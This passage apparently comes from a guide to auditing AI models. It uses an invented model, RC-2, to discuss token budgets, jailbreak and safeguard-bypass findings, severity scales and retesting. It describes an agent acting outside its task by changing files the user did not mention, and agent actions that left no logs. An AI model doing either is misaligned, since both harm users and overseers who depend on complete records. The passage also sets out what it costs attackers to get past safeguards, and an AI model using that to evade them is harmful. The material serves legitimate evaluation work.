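Many tests stop an agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* shows how much that limit can matter. The institute had seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack two simulated computer networks. The attack on a corporate network took 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system took seven. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

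Later results qualify the point about the plateau. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined five models on the corporate network. At 100 million tokens, three were still improving and two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens.

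AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested completed the corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An auditor who had stopped every run at 10 million could have accurately reported that none of the models completed the attack, and readers might easily have concluded that none of them could. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

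Auditors with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. Three billion tokens are enough for 300 runs of 10 million each or 30 runs of 100 million. The 300 short runs would very probably reveal a fault that occurs at random in one run in 100, but they would never reveal one that takes 50 million tokens to develop. The 30 long runs could reveal the slow fault, but would have only a 26 percent chance of revealing the one-in-100 fault. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of token budgets, so that readers can at least see whether performance was still rising when testing stopped.

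### The case for a short audit

Many of the faults that matter are not rare, so a ten-day audit can catch some of them before release despite these limits. The bypass in F1 works about 40 percent of the time, so testers who already have it have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in six attempts. Skilled attackers can also find such methods quickly, as AISI's testers did with GPT-5.6. A more thorough audit that ends after release comes too late for the first users.

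Kaur's analysis gives another reason to value skill over volume. In one example, a team's attacks succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign by this team multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. An auditor using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to get as much evidence, if an unsafe model did harm on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one half as often. Kaur invented these rates to illustrate the point, and a real team could learn its own only by attacking models whose faults were already known. A team that breaks into every model it tries is less useful here because its success does not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

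Short audits are also easier to fit into a release schedule and occupy fewer of the developer's staff. They can serve as an early warning. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If they show something worrying, specialists spend one or two weeks on manual work, and after that a full investigation can take several weeks. AISI did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch, which matters a great deal if nobody looks further after a clean result.

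Preparation can help evaluators get more done in a short testing period. AISI designs its tests and drafts parts of the report before it gets access to the model. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, although it acknowledges that nobody has defined "similar" precisely. Embedded evaluators could also save time because they would already know the company's systems.

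### What auditors can say when they find nothing

"No findings" means that a particular search did not find a fault. In the logging example, RC-2's auditors could write that the model did not try to switch off its logging in 300 runs on 30 named tasks, with at most 10 million tokens each. They could add that a rate of such attempts above 1 percent is unlikely if the runs were independent and the tasks resemble real use. They could not write that RC-2 never tries to switch off its logging. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical guarantees for agents, warns against presenting such bounds as unconditional safety claims, because the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

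The wording should be different for a search by skilled attackers. Auditors can state that two specialists spent a given number of hours on certain methods and found no bypass, but they should not attach a percentage to that result. They may also need to explain why a model failed. When Claude Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, AISI pointed out that it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. The failure was not necessarily evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

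OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the measures of effort that reports should include: turns, tokens, attempts and retries, elapsed time, the cost of running the model and, where applicable, the expected cost per success. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants auditors to call the result a lower bound.

Cost per success can change how a low success rate looks. If each attempt at a bypass costs an attacker $2 and one in 100 works, a success costs about $200, which many attackers could afford. OpenAI's list leaves out the auditors' own hours, which matter most in a search that depends on their ideas. For RC-2, a fuller statement might look like this:

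| Effort figure | RC-2 (invented) | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Ten working days, all on RC-2 | Whether the auditors had time to adapt or repeat tests |
| People | Four auditors, 260 hours in total | How much expert work those days contained |
| Access | Black-box, with the model's written reasoning | Which kinds of fault the auditors could hardly have found |
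| Agent runs | 300: 30 tasks, ten runs each | How far repeated tasks weaken the 1% bound |
| Limit per run | 200 steps or 10 million tokens; 14 runs reached a limit | Whether slow faults had a chance to appear |
| Search for bypasses | Two specialists, 90 hours, 41 methods; F1 then tried 30 times | How widely the auditors looked before they measured F1 |
| Checking | Software checked every run; people read 60 records | How easily a fault could have gone unrecognised |
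| Cost | $9,000 for running the model; $5 per successful use of F1 | Whether an attacker could afford a similar search |

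## Rating how serious a finding is

RC-2's auditors hand over three findings, and the developer must decide which should delay the release. Auditors help by giving each finding a severity, a rating of how serious it is under a stated rule. Readers need the rule to interpret the rating, because one firm's "High" may be another's "Medium".

Severity describes how much harm a fault could do. People often confuse it with likelihood, which is how often the harm will happen, and with difficulty, which is the skill, money or access an attacker would need. A bypass that helps someone build a weapon is severe even if only a few experts could use it. Severity is also separate from the auditors' confidence. Three departures in 300 runs leave the true rate of F2 uncertain, and the auditors should say so in the report, but if they lower the severity rating because their evidence is limited, they may hide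 a serious fault.

Capability levels add to the confusion because they use the same words as severity ratings. OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, such as how much it could help with a cyberattack, not how serious its flaws are. A model at the Critical level might have only trivial known flaws, and a flaw that exposes users' data could be critical even in a much weaker model. Capability levels are also hard to define permanently. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced cyber capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later.

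### How software scales work

Most software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, the rater first records whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. The rater then judges how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the affected system would lose, and how much other systems would lose. A fixed procedure turns these answers into the score.

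OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security, gives the example of an agent that keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. An attacker with an ordinary account can exploit this over a network, without anyone else's help, and fully compromise the affected system. The flaw scores 8.7, which is rated High because Critical starts at 9.0.

CVSS therefore mixes how bad a flaw is with how easy it is to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits rates the two separately. According to its *AI/ML Security and Safety*, every finding in its reports has a severity, a difficulty and a scenario showing how someone might exploit it. In the firm's public reports, low difficulty means roughly that public tools for the attack exist or that an attacker could easily script it. High difficulty means that the attacker needs privileged access, detailed technical knowledge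 or a second weakness. Separate ratings let a reader distinguish a dangerous flaw that few people could exploit from a moderate one that anybody could, which a single score of 6 would not.

The same severity word can also cover different score ranges in different rating systems. An analyst at Tripwire, a security company, compared examples to match Microsoft's severity words to CVSS scores, and put Microsoft's "Moderate" at 4.2 to 7.7. By that reading, a flaw that scores 7.5 is High in CVSS but Moderate at Microsoft.

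CVSS was never meant to predict attacks, though many organisations have used it that way. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that the US government has stopped using CVSS scores to set deadlines for its agencies to fix flaws. The government now uses a decision tree whose factors can include whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

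### What these scales miss in a model

A software flaw can usually be exploited on every attempt, but F1 worked in only 12 of 30. CVSS 4.0 lets a rater record that an attack may need several tries, but only as a yes or no, so a bypass that works 40 percent of the time gets the same mark as one that works once in 10,000 attempts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with separate fields for severity and prevalence, which is how often the flaw is likely to appear in use. Keeping the two separate at least stops a rater from lowering a flaw's severity rating because it is rare.

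The scope of a bypass is also harder to judge than the scope of a software flaw. A reviewer can usually trace what a missing check in a program exposes, but auditors who demonstrate a bypass on one request have to try it on others to find out how many it works on, if any.

The harm also depends on what the attacker could have done anyway. An attacker who breaks into a company's database gets data that was not available elsewhere, while one who tricks a model into explaining a hacking technique may get a worse version of a public tutorial. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) therefore argues that capability measurements need to be accompanied by an analysis of impact and of how attackers operate, and notes that researchers have put great effort into threats that never became practical.

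Finally, CVSS assumes an attacker. Nobody attacked RC-2 in the three runs where it left its task, so questions about the attacker's privileges have no sensible answer.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) was an early attempt to adapt a severity scale for software vulnerabilities to AI. The scale works well when an attacker uses a model to hurt somebody else. In prompt injection, for instance, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Microsoft rates this Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. Poisoning a model's training data is Critical if the model's output reaches other users but Low if only the attacker sees it. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope.

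If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, the table gives no severity rating. Microsoft calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. F1 would probably fall into this category, because the attacker is the user and any victims are outside the system. The table has no row for F2 either.

### A formula for agents

OWASP's draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), at version 0.8, covers agents more fully. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

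*uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor*

To get the factor sum, the rater scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The severity bands match those of CVSS, with Medium starting at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

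OWASP reasons that the same flaw can do more harm in an agent than in a passive tool. Letting an attacker inject commands into a database through a reporting tool is already serious, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

However, the formula goes much further than this argument supports. The more capable the agent, the less the flaw's own severity affects the score. Three of OWASP's own examples start with CVSS scores of 7.1, 8.7 and 9.4, and the formula raises them to 9.4, 9.7 and 9.9, all Critical, which gives a team little help in choosing what to repair first. Strong protections multiply the score by 0.67, which reduces even a 10 to 6.7, so no flaw behind them can rate above Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says it came from consensus among the designers, who still need data from real use. It also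 warns users not to average scores or read anything into a difference between 9.4 and 9.7.

The formula leaves out how often a fault occurs. Because unpredictability raises the score, an agent that failed in the same way every time could score lower than one that failed occasionally.

### Scales for jailbreaks

Three proposals published in 2026 cover only jailbreaks and rate them on similar questions. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests four axes for the US government to use in rating them. The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework later reached version 1.0, and Tom's Hardware explains how it works in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

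| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | – | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| Does it work in long conversations and for agents? | – | Depth | – |

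Anthropic's draft adds the scores on its four axes and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters can raise the level, for example if no repair is possible soon, but they cannot lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks as an example of CJS-4, and help with an attack that common tutorials already teach as an example of CJS-0.

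If the attacker gains nothing beyond what existing tools provide, the scoring stops at zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would give the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the model was compared with.

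The Forum scores each of its axes from 0 to 3. It groups gain and scope as severity, and ease of deployment and discovery as likelihood, then combines the two into one rating. Gain again matters most and sets upper and lower limits on the final rating. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Showing severity and likelihood separately improves on Anthropic's single total. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. F1 could therefore get a lower score while the auditors keep it secret and a higher one once somebody posts it online, even though the model and the potential harm would be unchanged. Such a score makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but "severity" is a misleading name for it.

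All three scales concern misuse by people, and the two industry scales cover only cyberattacks. None of them would rate F2 or F3.

### When attempts are cheap

An earlier version of Anthropic's criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, rated jailbreaks low on ease of weaponization if they needed skilled prompting and many retries. The need for skilled prompting limits who can use a jailbreak, but the need for retries may not, because a script can automate them.

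The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At $2 an attempt, that gives the $5 already listed for F1. With only 30 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 23 and 59 percent, which puts the cost between $3.40 and $8.80, a difference that hardly matters to an attacker.

A bypass that works once in 1,000 attempts would cost $2,000 per success on average. An attacker who wanted to be 95 percent sure of at least one success would need a budget of about $6,000. Whether that is cheap depends on what the success is worth, so OpenAI recommends judging a low success rate against what the attackers in question could afford.

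The calculation leaves out the developer's response. If the developer closes an account after 20 failed attempts, someone using F1 would rarely lose one, but someone relying on the one-in-1,000 bypass would lose about 50 for each success. The attacker also has to recognise a success. If only some of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to tell which, the expert's time may cost far more than the attempts.

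Finding a bypass adds a one-time cost. RC-2's specialists spent 90 hours searching, or $13,500 at $150 an hour. Spread over 1,000 uses, this adds $13.50 to the $5 cost of each use. If somebody publishes the method, everyone else pays only the $5.

The non-profit FAR.AI has estimated what such a search costs with publicly documented techniques. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200. However, testers at the UK AI Security Institute did break GPT-5.6. Changes to its safeguards may explain some of the difference, but the institute's experts also invent their own attacks. The $14,200 is best read as the amount spent on known methods without success.

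Cost per success doesn't apply to F2, because nobody is trying to make the agent leave its task. The developer can instead estimate damage per 1,000 tasks. If the agent left its task 1 percent of the time, and each of those ten departures took $50 of somebody's time to fix, the damage would be $500. An average like this could still obscure a single departure that does far more harm, such as deleting a company's records.

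### RC-2's findings under two schemes

Rating the three findings requires some further invented details. F1 gets RC-2 to write working attack code for several kinds of business software. In the three runs in F2, the agent changed files the user had not mentioned, but the user could restore them. F3 means some of the agent's actions left no record.

Under the first scheme, AIVSS, RC-2 scores 1 on each of four factors because it acts without approval, takes its instructions in ordinary language, behaves unpredictably, and can write and run code. It scores 0.5 on tools, context, opacity and memory, and 0 on the other two, so the factor sum is 6. The threat multiplier is the default 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1. The second scheme rates severity and difficulty separately, as Trail of Bits does.

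| Finding | AIVSS | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, safeguard bypass | 5.8 (Medium) or 8.0 (High) | High | Medium |
| F2, acting outside the task | 8.0 (High) | Medium | Does not apply |
| F3, missing logs | 5.8 (Medium) | Low | Does not apply |

F1 gets two AIVSS scores because reasonable raters could start from different CVSS scores. One could give RC-2 a 0, arguing that RC-2 itself loses no confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another might give it 5.3, counting the defeated safeguard as a small loss of integrity. Neither score reflects the harm to companies the code could be used against. A rater using the second scheme can write that harm into the exploit scenario and rate it High. The difficulty is Medium because the method is easy to use, but an outsider would first have to discover it.

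For F2, the small changes to files give a CVSS score of 5.3, and the agent's features add 2.7. AIVSS thus rates what an agent like this might do when it leaves its task, while the second scheme's Medium rating reflects what it did in three runs. With so few cases, the higher rating may be the more prudent one. But that rating also depends heavily on the threat multiplier, which is about attackers. A rater who decided F2 was "theoretical" because nobody had exploited it would set the multiplier to 0.5 and get 6.7, or Medium.

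F3 starts from a CVSS score of 0 because missing logs do no damage by themselves, so all of its 5.8 comes from the agent's features. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the flaw. That advice doesn't suit F3, since a programmer could fix the logging in a few lines of code. Still, a rating of Low may understate the problem. OWASP counts untraceable agents among its ten core risks because investigators cannot reconstruct what happened. In RC-2's case, missing logs could also have prevented the auditors from seeing further departures, so F3 weakens the evidence for F2's rate.

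### Whether raters agree

The two scores for F1 come from one initial judgement, and people make such judgements differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated parts of the scale inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 participants rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 percent gave different severity ratings. Most participants still considered CVSS useful. The study predates version 4.0, which might produce more or less consistent ratings.

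There seems to be no comparable study of AIVSS or of the jailbreak scales. Research on automated judges measures how closely a program can match a set of labels, not whether two experts would put the same jailbreak in the same severity band. For example, *SceneJailEval* (Jiang and Li, 2026) reports that its system for evaluating jailbreaks scored 0.917, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that counts both missed and false detections. Experts might agree less about jailbreaks than about software, because they must also judge what other models and tools can do at the time.

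Auditors can collect a little evidence themselves on how well they agree about seriousness. Two of RC-2's four auditors could rate each finding separately before discussing it, and the report could give both ratings. Three findings are too few to measure agreement in general, but readers would see which findings the two auditors rated the same.

### Who sets the final rating

The developer knows how it will deploy the model, who will have access and what other protections exist. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, argue that no outsider can rate a risk for the organisation that bears it, that outsiders tend to lack this context or exaggerate, and that AI tools also inflate severity. Their argument is persuasive for a company deciding which of its own servers to repair first. It is weaker for F1, because people outside the company bear much of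 the risk and the developer has a release date to meet.

Resilient Cyber raises a similar objection to the scales themselves, arguing that a framework owned by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as a scoring system run by software vendors. It would prefer a framework maintained by an independent body such as OWASP.

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when the parties have no common scale for rating a finding. Researchers at Amazon and elsewhere reported a jailbreak to US officials. CNAS recounts that Anthropic called it potentially "narrow, non-universal" and said it had received only verbal evidence, while the government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The government's point concerned confidence in the report and did not address Anthropic's claim about the jailbreak's breadth. The Commerce Department barred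 foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access.

Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the behaviour. If so, the attacker gained nothing new, and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale, published after the dispute. That rule is sound in principle, but it relies heavily on a comparison that the developer may have run itself, so others need to be able to repeat the comparison.

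When the auditors and the developer disagree on a rating, the audit report can include both ratings and record where they differ. For F1, the auditors might write: "Auditors: High. Developer: Medium. The developer believes two public models can write the same code. We gave both models the same 20 requests on 14 May, and neither produced working code." A third party could then check the one fact in dispute. Before the audit, the developer and the auditors should also agree on whose rating decides whether a finding blocks the release, because once F1 has a rating, both will know which answer delays the launch.

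## Checking again after findings are corrected

The developer of the invented RC-2 corrects what it can and sends the auditors RC-3. In a re-review, the auditors check for themselves whether the developer has corrected each fault they reported. When a developer says "we fixed F1", it could be making any of three claims:

- The reported bypass no longer works.
- The class of fault is gone, so variations on the bypass don't work either.
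- Nothing else got worse as a result of the correction.

Auditors can check whether the reported bypass still works by repeating their original attempts on the corrected model. To check whether similar bypasses remain, skilled attackers have to search again. Auditors also have to repeat tests that the earlier version passed, including harmless requests, to check that the correction hasn't caused new problems. A filter that blocked every request, for example, would stop the reported bypass but would also block harmless requests.

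A retest of only safety or only usefulness can mislead, because one can improve while the other gets worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card compares how the new model, Sol, and GPT-5.5 respond to difficult biology requests without outside filters. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the share of harmless requests correctly accepted rose from 91.7 to 98.9 percent, while the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 percent.

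### Five statuses

AI auditors have no agreed list of statuses, but five cover most outcomes:

- Corrected: the auditors repeated the test on the new version and the fault did not appear in a stated number of attempts.
- Partly corrected: the fault appears less often, or on fewer kinds of request.
- Not corrected: the auditors repeated the test and found no clear improvement.
- Accepted by the developer: the developer has decided to release the model with the fault and has given a reason.
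- Could not be verified: the developer reports a correction, but the auditors could not test it, or could not test it enough.

The report should give the model version beside each status, since a fault corrected in RC-3 could return in the next version. For findings marked "accepted", it should also state whether the fault remains in full or in part, because "accepted" only describes a decision. The auditors and the developer should agree before the retest how many clean attempts count as "corrected", or they will argue about it a few days before launch.

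System cards tend to use looser words, such as "addressed", "mitigated" and "patched". In its card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI describes 16 submissions from expert testers that exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either patched each one or decided on review that the content was allowed. It may have been right to allow that content, but those findings were withdrawn rather than corrected, and readers cannot tell how many of the 16 were handled this way.

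### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model in six hours. The jailbreak produced prohibited content on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

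OpenAI does not explain what the problem was. The Decoder, a technology news site, says it was in the deployed version, whereas OpenAI says it was in the version provided for testing. A fault in the deployed version might have left users with weaker safeguards, while a fault in the test version need not have affected them. OpenAI has more direct knowledge of what happened, but a published manifest for each version would let outsiders check its account.

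OpenAI also reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external testing campaigns. This does not show that it blocked the institute's jailbreak, because OpenAI describes those campaigns separately and does not say whether anyone retried the institute's attack on the final configuration. The accurate status for that attack at launch was therefore "could not be verified".

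The institute was able to retest GPT-5.6 after corrections, and jailbroke it in every round. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks as an agent, apparently without making it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but that wording leaves it unclear whether the work succeeded. OpenAI does state that, before launch, it mitigated all the findings from the four private firms that also attacked the model.

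The institute expected that further testing would find similar jailbreaks. So even if every reported attack had stopped working, the model was still vulnerable to attacks of the same kind. OpenAI itself thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

If that is the aim, the useful measure in a re-review is how much work the next jailbreak takes. Hours are hard to compare, though. The institute could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' labels as they appeared. Real attackers would have none of this, so they would probably need longer. Testers also learn from each round, so a second jailbreak that takes half as long doesn't prove that the safeguards have weakened.

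In OpenAI's own retest, its best automated attack stopped working. This is clear evidence about that attack, but not about attacks OpenAI had not seen.

### Corrections that outsiders did check

A longer engagement in 2025 provides better evidence of improvement. That May, the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about weekly over the summer. Readers can follow the findings across three OpenAI publications.

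In July, OpenAI reported in the ChatGPT agent card that four rounds of testing and patching had found seven universal attacks. It had patched all seven and planned to share the updated system with the institute for more testing. In August, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that one of the institute's jailbreaks evaded every layer of protection, and that the company was still patching it when the card was published. GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, so the earlier patches had apparently not removed this kind of flaw.

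By September, the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It considered the safeguards substantially stronger than at the start, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Towards the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned.

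After repeated tests, the institute, an outside body, judged that such attacks had become harder to find. This is probably the most useful finding it could have made about the class of fault. It is less useful to anyone interested in a particular report, because OpenAI does not list the reports or give a retest result for each.

The same publication describes two flaws that the US government's CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. CAISI's testers combined them with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day but does not mention a retest by CAISI. A first check would have taken very little work, because if the attack still succeeded half the time, there would be only a 3 percent chance of five independent attempts all failing.

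The testing of Claude Fable 5 came closer to a before-and-after comparison. By the time of the dispute over the model's reported jailbreak, testers inside and outside Anthropic had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards. According to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak. The company then trained a new classifier to block the kind of request described in the jailbreak report. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

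Testing both the old and new safeguards is the right design, but a general verdict covering both gives little idea of what the correction achieved. The side effect is easier to see, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports this.

### The gpt-oss review

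The most detailed public record of corrections comes from the gpt-oss review, in which outsiders assessed OpenAI's worst-case experiment rather than the model itself. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports in the model card that it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

It also explains why it declined the other three urgent ones:

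- Reviewers wanted it to repeat all the tests with a stronger harness that keeps the best of several attempts. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA, a test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures, from the criteria for judging how dangerous a model is. OpenAI agreed that the test was imperfect but said that nothing else gave the same signal.
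- They proposed adjusting the comparison with closed models for those models' refusals. OpenAI said closed models already rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would show little.

These entries are much like "accepted by the developer", because a critic can disagree with the reason given. However, the card gives reasons for only three of the 11 recommendations that OpenAI did not act on. The reviewers received more, since OpenAI sent METR its reasons for declining recommendations.

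METR then checked the published paper against the 17 recommendations it had made and counted eight as implemented, while OpenAI had counted nine. METR (2025) classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed.

The partly addressed recommendation was for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High capability. OpenAI's card lists it as implemented because OpenAI had clarified the text. METR found that the criteria were still unpublished and raised the matter again. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risk in advance, but it did not share them. This disagreement probably explains the difference between eight and nine.

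METR could also be lenient. It had asked for graphs showing how performance on the biology and cyber tests changed as the model did more work, and it counted this recommendation as implemented although it found a graph for only one test.

Some of the totals are inconsistent. If METR submitted 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers submitted five. But METR marked only six of its own as urgent, so the other reviewers would have had to submit six urgent ones to reach OpenAI's total of 12 urgent recommendations. OpenAI may have split or merged some recommendations. Readers could check this if each recommendation had kept the same identifier throughout, as F1 does from RC-2 to RC-3.

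In this re-review, METR checked what OpenAI had written but did not repeat the experiments. OpenAI had accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, so a slower correction would not have received a status.

### Retesting RC-3

The invented developer produced RC-3 by training the model further, tightening its output filter and repairing the logging code. Because the weights have changed, the manifest requires a new check of both F1 and F2. The auditors have two more working days.

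The F1 bypass fails all 30 times in the retest, so the correction clearly had some effect. If the bypass still worked 40 percent of the time, 30 failures in a row would happen in about one in 4.5 million retests. Even at 23 percent, the bottom of the plausible range for RC-2, they would happen in about one in 2,500.

The size of the correction's effect is less certain, because 30 failed attempts only put the 95 percent upper bound on the bypass's success rate at about 9.5 percent. At $2 an attempt, a bypass that worked that often would cost about $21 per success. That is about four times the original $5, but many attackers could still pay it. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the auditors would need 299 attempts with no successes, which would cost about $600. If software can judge most of the answers, the auditors have little reason to stop at 30.

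The auditors should also test requests that the developer has not seen. The developer had their original prompts and may have used them to train RC-3, so the model could have learned to refuse little beyond those prompts. Two specialists therefore spend 12 hours trying variations and find none that works. Because the original search took 90 hours, this is only modest evidence that the whole class of fault has been fixed.

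F2 is much harder to retest because it was already rare. The auditors complete 30 agent runs on RC-3, and the agent never leaves its task. But if the rate were still 1 percent, all 30 runs would be clean 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰). The auditors again need about 300 clean runs before they can treat an unchanged 1 percent rate as unlikely.

Even then, they would know more about RC-3 than about the correction's effect. RC-2's true rate might have been as low as 0.2 percent, in which case 300 runs would all be clean 55 percent of the time without any correction. A direct comparison of the two versions is also weak evidence that the correction worked. Suppose RC-2 and RC-3 were equally likely to leave their task, and the auditors ran each version 300 times and saw three departures in total. All three would occur on RC-2 about 12 percent of the time by chance. To get that figure below 5 percent,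 the auditors would need 513 clean runs on RC-3.

The auditors could save time by concentrating on the tasks where RC-2 went wrong. If the three departures came from three different tasks, each task failed once in ten runs. At a true failure rate of 10 percent, an uncorrected fault would be unlikely to produce 29 clean runs of a task, so checking all three would take 87 runs. But those tasks may have failed by chance. If every task had a true failure rate of 1 percent, all 87 runs would be clean 42 percent of the time even without any correction.

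F3 is simple to check. A reviewer reads the repaired code, runs the software and confirms that the missing entries now appear. But the repair makes F2 harder to check, because better logs may reveal departures that nobody could see on RC-2. If the auditors count more departures on RC-3, they should rerun RC-2 with the repaired logging before concluding that RC-3 is worse.

| Finding (invented) | RC-2 | RC-3 | Status on RC-3 | Still uncertain |
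|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, safeguard bypass | Worked in 12 of 30 attempts | Worked in 0 of 30 | Corrected, for the reported bypass | The rate could be as high as 9.5%; 12 hours of search found no working variation |
| F2, acting outside the task | 3 of 300 runs | 0 of 30 runs | Could not be verified | An unchanged 1% rate would give this result 74% of the time |
| F3, missing logs | Some logs missing | Logs present, code read | Corrected | RC-2 may have had departures that nobody recorded |

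The table leaves out side effects. During the original audit, the auditors sent 200 harmless coding requests to RC-2, and its safeguards blocked four. RC-3's safeguards block 14 of the same 200. The auditors should record this as a new finding on RC-3, because the developer may be tempted to loosen the filter after launch to block fewer harmless requests, which could bring F1 back.

The developer still has to decide what to do about F2. Another 270 agent runs could probably finish overnight, though people would need longer to check the records. If the developer releases RC-3 without these runs, the report should keep the status "could not be verified" and add that the developer accepted the uncertainty.

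## Stating assumptions, exclusions and when conclusions lapse

When the auditors of the invented RC-3 marked F1 as corrected, they took it for granted that the service they were attacking really was RC-3. They may have had good reason to, but readers can judge that only if the report mentions it. An audit report can describe what the auditors left unchecked, and what could later undo their conclusions, under four headings:

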